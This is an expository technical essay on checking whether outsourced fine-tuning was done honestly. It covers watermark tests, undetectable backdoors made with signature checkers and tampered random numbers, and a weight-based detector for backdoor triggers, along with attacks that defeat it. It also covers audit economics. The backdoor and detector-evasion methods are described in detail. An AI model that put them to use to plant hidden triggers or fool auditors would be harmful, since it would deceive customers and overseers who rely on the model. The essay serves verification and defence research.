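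*Trusting What You Cannot See* formally defines a full check of fine-tuning. The check must establish that the provider started from weights with a known hash and ran the agreed number of steps on the agreed data with the agreed settings, and that nobody poisoned the data, degraded the training or tampered with the weights. These conditions cover every training step, whereas a mark test establishes one fact about the finished model. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing training runs, argues that marks alone are not enough, because a provider can skip work while preserving the triggers and the model's overall performance. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly treats marks in generated text as a complement to checks on training, not a replacement.

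For published schemes, the premise that testing takes little effort is the easiest to defend. vTune needs about ten queries, and testing with sensitive images often takes three. Most of the customer's effort goes into preparation, such as making the key, planting the records or enrolling a model with an auditor.

### Guessing, copying and implanting

A dishonest provider might guess the mark, copy it from a model that already has it, or implant it without doing the rest of the work.

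Guessing is the least of the three threats, since a longer random signature makes it as unlikely as the customer likes.

A provider can cheat by copying an old model if the customer uses the same mark more than once. Suppose the firm orders a new fine-tune every quarter and plants the same trigger in each quarter's records. The provider can return last quarter's model, which gives the signature ten times out of ten. Using a new random mark for every order prevents this, and PoLO's nonce serves the same purpose.

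The provider legitimately receives the mark with the training data and can implant it in a finished model, as Adi and colleagues showed. Using a longer or fresh signature does not prevent this. vTune has a mild form of the same problem, because training on a small part of the data can be enough to teach the model the mark. PoLO relies on an assumption about what a rational attacker would spend.

The premise depends on how two amounts of computation compare. Let *C*_train be the computation needed for the agreed training, and *C*_mark the least computation needed to produce a model that passes the mark test and any accuracy test. The customer needs *C*_mark to be at least as large as *C*_train. An experiment with a particular attack can only show that *C*_mark is no higher than the computation that attack uses. Cryptography provides lower bounds on the computation needed to guess a key, but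 neither vTune nor PoLO has a comparable bound for implanting a mark.

There is also reason to doubt that cryptography could ensure that only the agreed model can learn a mark planted in data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that any training procedure which installs a backdoor from labelled examples also learns the backdoor's trigger rule from those examples. A rule that was too hard to learn would never get into the model. The paper concerns hostile backdoors, but the argument seems to apply equally to a customer's mark. If the agreed model can learn the mark from the planted records, so can another learner with the same records. The proof doesn't show that the other learner would need less computation, which depends on how simple the rule is. A rule such as "when the question ends with this phrase, begin the answer with that one" is very simple.

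### A theorem about marks and limited computation

A lower bound on the provider's work would need a theory in which both sides have limited computing power. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) develops one. The verifier, Alice, trains a classifier *f* and gives it to the prover, Bob, with a list of queries. Bob sends back his answers. Both are Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates, and the number of gates limits how much each can compute.

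Alice has a watermark if four conditions hold:

- **Correctness:** *f* is wrong on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
- **Uniqueness:** a prover with Alice's resources can answer the queries with an error rate of at most 2ε, for instance by training its own model from scratch.
- **Unremovability:** every prover below some smaller size has an error rate above 2ε on the queries, even though it has *f*.
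- **Undetectability:** provers of that smaller size can't tell the queries from ordinary inputs.

The mark in this scheme consists of mistakes. Someone who relies on Alice's classifier gets the special queries wrong, while someone who trained independently gets most of them right.

Głuch and colleagues prove that every learning task their theorem covers has at least one of three things: a watermark, an adversarial defence, or a transferable attack. An adversarial defence is a classifier whose owner can recognise queries designed to fool it. A transferable attack is a way of making queries that look ordinary but fool every model an equally well-resourced opponent could train. The theorem doesn't determine which a given task has, so it doesn't guarantee a watermark for any particular task.

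Its guarantees are also weak in ways that matter to a customer. If Alice's circuit has *S* gates, the watermark is secure only against provers with fewer than roughly √*S*/log *S* gates. Ignoring constants, a trillion-gate circuit would protect the mark only against provers with fewer than about 25,000 gates. In the formal version, such a prover may still remove the mark with a probability of up to 19/24 (79%), and Alice's own classifier is guaranteed to be accurate with a probability of only 10/24 (42%). The proof also guarantees only that one of the three options exists for at least a third of all input sizes.

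The theorem covers classification with two labels and one correct answer per input, so it doesn't apply to generated text. More importantly for outsourcing, Alice trains the model herself, and Bob is a user who may be passing it off as his own. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a provider carried out training that Alice ordered.

### Keeping the mark and adding something else

Suppose the provider trains on all 100,000 of the firm's records, including the 500 marked ones. It also adds a backdoor, using 50 records of its own that teach the model to recommend a particular supplier whenever a question contains an odd phrase. The firm sends its ten marked questions and gets ten signatures, because the model can learn the second trigger without losing the first. The signatures are evidence that the provider trained on the firm's data, but they don't show whether the model has a backdoor.

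A fragile mark wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because it was already in the model when the firm accepted it. A mark that tolerates compression may also miss later changes.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that no practical amount of testing can rule out a second trigger. In its example, a bank pays a provider to train a classifier for loan applications, and the provider wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

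Their most general construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. The provider proceeds as follows:

1. It trains the classifier as agreed, or takes any finished classifier.
2. It treats one part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature.
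3. It adds a small network that runs alongside the classifier and uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that message.
4. If the signature is valid, the added network changes the answer. Otherwise the classifier's own answer goes through.
5. To use the backdoor, the provider signs the message part of an application and writes the signature into the remaining part.

This works for any classifier. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

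Testing the classifier's answers can reveal the backdoor only by finding an input on which the altered and unaltered classifiers disagree. Every such input contains a valid signature, so a test that found one in a reasonable time could also be used to forge signatures. If one in 2¹²⁸ candidate signatures is valid, a tester who tries a billion random candidates a second for a century has about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a valid one. Assuming that forging signatures is infeasible, more sophisticated searches fail too, even if the tester can read the altered network's complete description.

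A watermark test also works by checking the model's answers. The provider can train a model honestly, with the customer's mark in it, and then add the signature checker. The marked questions contain no valid signatures, so the model answers them exactly as before.

An auditor who reads the network may still notice something resembling a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide in this construction. The auditor could also replay the training, which would produce a network without the checker. Their other constructions are meant to withstand inspection of the weights.

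### A backdoor in the random numbers

One of these constructions applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer. For an input *x*, the classifier computes

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ))).

The method draws *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies each entry of *g*ᵢ by the matching entry of *x* and adds the results.

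A dishonest provider draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, which depends on a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts the angle in every cosine term by about half a turn. If an angle moves from 0.1 to 0.6 of a turn, for example, its cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the classifier's answer flips.

Distinguishing these numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these lattice problems to design systems meant to resist quantum computers. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for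 random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, assuming that a different problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

Because the provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, neither a proof that it did so nor a replay that reuses its random numbers would reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Supplying the numbers is practical when the customer is buying only computing power. It is harder when the provider also chooses the training method, a case Goldwasser and colleagues leave open.

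Briefly retraining the delivered model may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but further gradient descent doesn't change it. Adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change to the input that triggers it, but a provider that knows the noise level can prepare for it.

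In 2022, the results on backdoors that withstand inspection covered a narrow range of models. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether undetectable backdoors are possible in networks with less special structure than those that use cosines.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) partly answers this by constructing a backdoor for deep networks. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. When the compression in the first layer is strong, the backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The construction requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither stretch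 nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that someone without the key to the 2022 cosine construction can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, so the key gives its owner little extra power. They describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. These results therefore don't prove that the firm's provider could hide a backdoor in an ordinary fine-tuned language model from a full inspection. The result about testing affects the firm most, because the firm can only use the model through an interface.

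### Backdoors that an auditor can read from the weights

Backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning can be much easier to find. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered parts of trigger phrases from small language models without running the suspect models.

Khilar trained the models to answer questions about capital cities, many of which included a wrong suggested answer. Clean models learned to give the correct capital anyway. Poisoned models learned to agree with the user whenever the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which appeared in 12.5% of the training examples.

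The auditor needs the suspect's weights, the base model and a few clean fine-tunes of that base. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a clean reference model from the suspect's to get the difference, Δ*W*, for the matrices that read the input to each early layer.
2. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, calculate σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖, averaged over the matrices being examined. Here *x*ₖ is the token's usual representation at that layer in the base model, and the result measures how strongly the difference acts on the token.
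3. Compare the result with the mean μ and standard deviation *s* for the same token across pairs of clean models: *z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*))/*s*(*k*).
4. Take each token's highest *z* across the layers and report the token with the highest value, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The comparison in step 3 is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Suppose one token scores 6.5 in the suspect model, but clean models average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its *z* is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 against a clean-model average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z* is 5, so the method picks it despite its lower raw score.

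On SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top candidate out of about 50,000 tokens belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker left the first six layers untouched during poisoning, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases.

Two other attackers defeated it. One left the first 13 layers untouched during poisoning and then filled them with changes of a normal size, cutting recovery to 0 of 16. The other knew the auditor's formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. Recovery fell to zero for both triggers tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. A provider that knows how the auditor will inspect its models could do the same.

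The study covers one artificial task, one kind of misbehaviour and no model with more than half a billion weights. Khilar cites another detector based on weights alone whose score fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A score of 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Finding the trigger also wasn't enough to remove the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values.

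The trigger the firm planted would also complicate an auditor's scan of its model. The method reports only the top-ranked token, so the vTune phrase might rank first and hide the provider's trigger. The auditor would have to exclude the firm's phrases or examine a longer list.

Kaneko's result helps explain why auditors can recover some backdoors but perhaps not others. If a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, an auditor who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a single hidden position, and both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

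The proof doesn't cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or by editing the weights directly. A dishonest provider can use either of these methods as well as the labels, while someone who slips bad records into the firm's dataset can use only the labels. Reconstruction also requires examples that trigger the backdoor, and a firm that doesn't know the backdoor exists has none.

### Testing the same mark more than once

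Testing can expose the key. When the firm sends its ten marked questions through the provider's interface, the provider can see that all ten end with the same phrase. Even if it failed to find the marked records in the training data, it now has the trigger from the questions and the signature from its model's answers. It can then switch to a cheaper model and use a filter to add the signature, so the firm would learn almost nothing from a second audit.

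Adi and colleagues describe a similar problem with earlier marks in model weights. The owner could use the verification key only once, because anyone who learned it could remove the mark. In outsourcing, revealing the key mainly helps someone who wants to forge the mark.

If the firm plants ten independent pairs of trigger and signature and uses a different pair in each audit, it gets ten audits before the provider has seen them all. It can also publish a cryptographic commitment to each pair before training starts. Opening one commitment leaves the others hidden, and the firm can't later invent a mark that the provider never received.

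Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. A test that wrongly fails an honest provider 1% of the time has an 11% chance of doing so at least once in 12 independent monthly audits. With daily audits, the chance over a year is 97%. To keep the yearly rate near 1% with monthly audits, the firm needs either a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% per test or a rule to retest with new questions before accusing the provider.

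In a dispute, the firm may also have to convince an arbitrator. Adi and colleagues call a scheme privately verifiable if the owner of the secret key must give it to the arbitrator and trust the arbitrator not to release it. In a publicly verifiable scheme, the owner can use an interactive protocol to convince anyone who has the model and the public key, without revealing the secret key.

Publishing the test alone doesn't achieve this. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that letting third parties detect a mark gives away information they can use to remove or forge it. Publishing the list of green tokens described earlier would let anyone count them, but also let anyone write text that scores highly. *DHMark* (2026) therefore distinguishes public detection, which lets anyone run the test, from public verifiability, which also requires that the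 published information doesn't help a forger. Even then, the paper claims only that a text contains evidence authorised by the issuer, not that the issuer's model wrote all of it.

Making a mark publicly detectable, unforgeable and robust at the same time is difficult. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) considers an image mark built from a digital signature, a stable summary of the image and a method for embedding the signature. The mark survives only changes to the image that both the summary and the embedding survive.

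*PVMark* (2025) keeps the key secret and has the key holder prove in zero knowledge that the detection test ran correctly. The holder commits to the key in advance, so it can't later switch to one that gives a result it prefers. An auditor in an outsourcing dispute could use such a proof to show both sides that it had reported the result honestly. The customer would still need a separate reason to believe that the mark was evidence that the agreed work had been done.

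Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a model's creator can use the backdoor in their construction as a proof of origin. The creator reveals a secret input, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for it as for an all-zero input. Nobody without the secret can feasibly find such an input. The proof works only once because it reveals the input, but zero-knowledge proofs could make it reusable.

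The mark is unforgeable and publicly verifiable, but it isn't evidence of training effort. The secret comes from the way the creator draws the first layer, which training never changes. A provider would therefore have a valid proof before the first training step and could present it without training the model at all. This weakens Bogdanov and colleagues' interpretation of the mark as evidence of who trained the model.

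### Marks as a first screen before replay

A customer can still make good use of a mark that catches only some kinds of cheating, as long as it also replays some jobs at random. Suppose a company orders 100 training jobs at $10,000 each. It checks the mark on every job, at 0.1% of the training cost, and has an auditor fully replay a random 5% of jobs. If *C* is the cost of training, the expected cost of verification per job is

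0.001*C* + 0.05 × *C* = 0.051*C*,

or $510. For all 100 jobs, that makes $51,000, compared with $1 million for replaying everything. The mark checks account for only $1,000 of it.

The company will probably also want to replay every job that fails the mark test. If 2% of honest jobs fail, the expected cost rises to 0.1% + 2% + (98% × 5%), or 7% of the training cost. If the mark is unreliable, the extra replays can cost far more than the tests.

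The mark test helps most when a provider does no training. Random replay would catch that provider on a given job only 5% of the time, while the mark test would catch it almost every time. A provider that trains on a tenth of the records and keeps the mark passes the test, and only replay is likely to catch it. A job that passes the mark test must therefore remain eligible for replay. The provider should also have to commit to its checkpoints before it learns which jobs the auditor has chosen.

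*OVIG* uses a similar form of optimistic auditing, in which the verifier accepts most work without a full check and examines some closely. It compares gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights, and sets its tolerance from measured differences between honest runs.

### How large the fine has to be

If an auditor replays 5% of jobs, a provider has a 95% chance of going undetected each time it cheats. Whether the audits deter cheating then depends on the penalty.

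The provider that trains on a tenth of the records saves about $9,000 on a $10,000 job. Let *G* be that saving, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the fine. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected fine is larger than the saving:

*pF* > *G*, so *F* > *G*/*p* = $9,000/0.05 = $180,000.

The fine has to exceed 18 times the price of the job. If a provider that gets caught must also redo the work, it loses the saving, so the fine need only exceed $171,000.

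More frequent replay reduces the fine but costs the customer more. The table assumes that replay always detects this kind of cheating.

| Share of jobs replayed | Verification cost per $10,000 job, including the mark check | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $510 | $180,000 |
| 20% | $2,010 | $45,000 |
| 50% | $5,010 | $18,000 |
| 100% | $10,010 | $9,000 |

If replay detects the cheating only 80% of the time, auditing 5% of jobs gives a detection rate of 4%, and the fine must exceed $225,000.

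The provider also has to be able to pay the fine. A company with $50,000 to lose will treat a $180,000 fine as a $50,000 one, so the customer would need to catch cheating more than 18% of the time. A deposit held by a third party would make the penalty more credible, though few providers would put up $180,000 for a $10,000 job. The loss of future business can replace part of the fine if the provider expects to earn more from the customer by staying honest.

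Large fines make errors in the replay expensive for honest providers. If differences between GPUs make 1% of honest replays fail, an honest provider faces a 0.05% chance of a $180,000 fine on each job, an expected loss of $90. It would probably add this amount to its price or refuse the contract. Replay that reproduces the weights exactly therefore suits this arrangement much better than replay with a loose tolerance.

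The calculation also assumes that the provider cheats to save money on training. Someone who plants a backdoor may gain far more than $9,000. If the loan backdoor were worth $1 million to its owner, a 5% chance of detection would deter them only if the fine were above $20 million. The replay would also have to be able to reveal the backdoor, which it couldn't do if the auditor had accepted random numbers that the provider chose to hide the backdoor.
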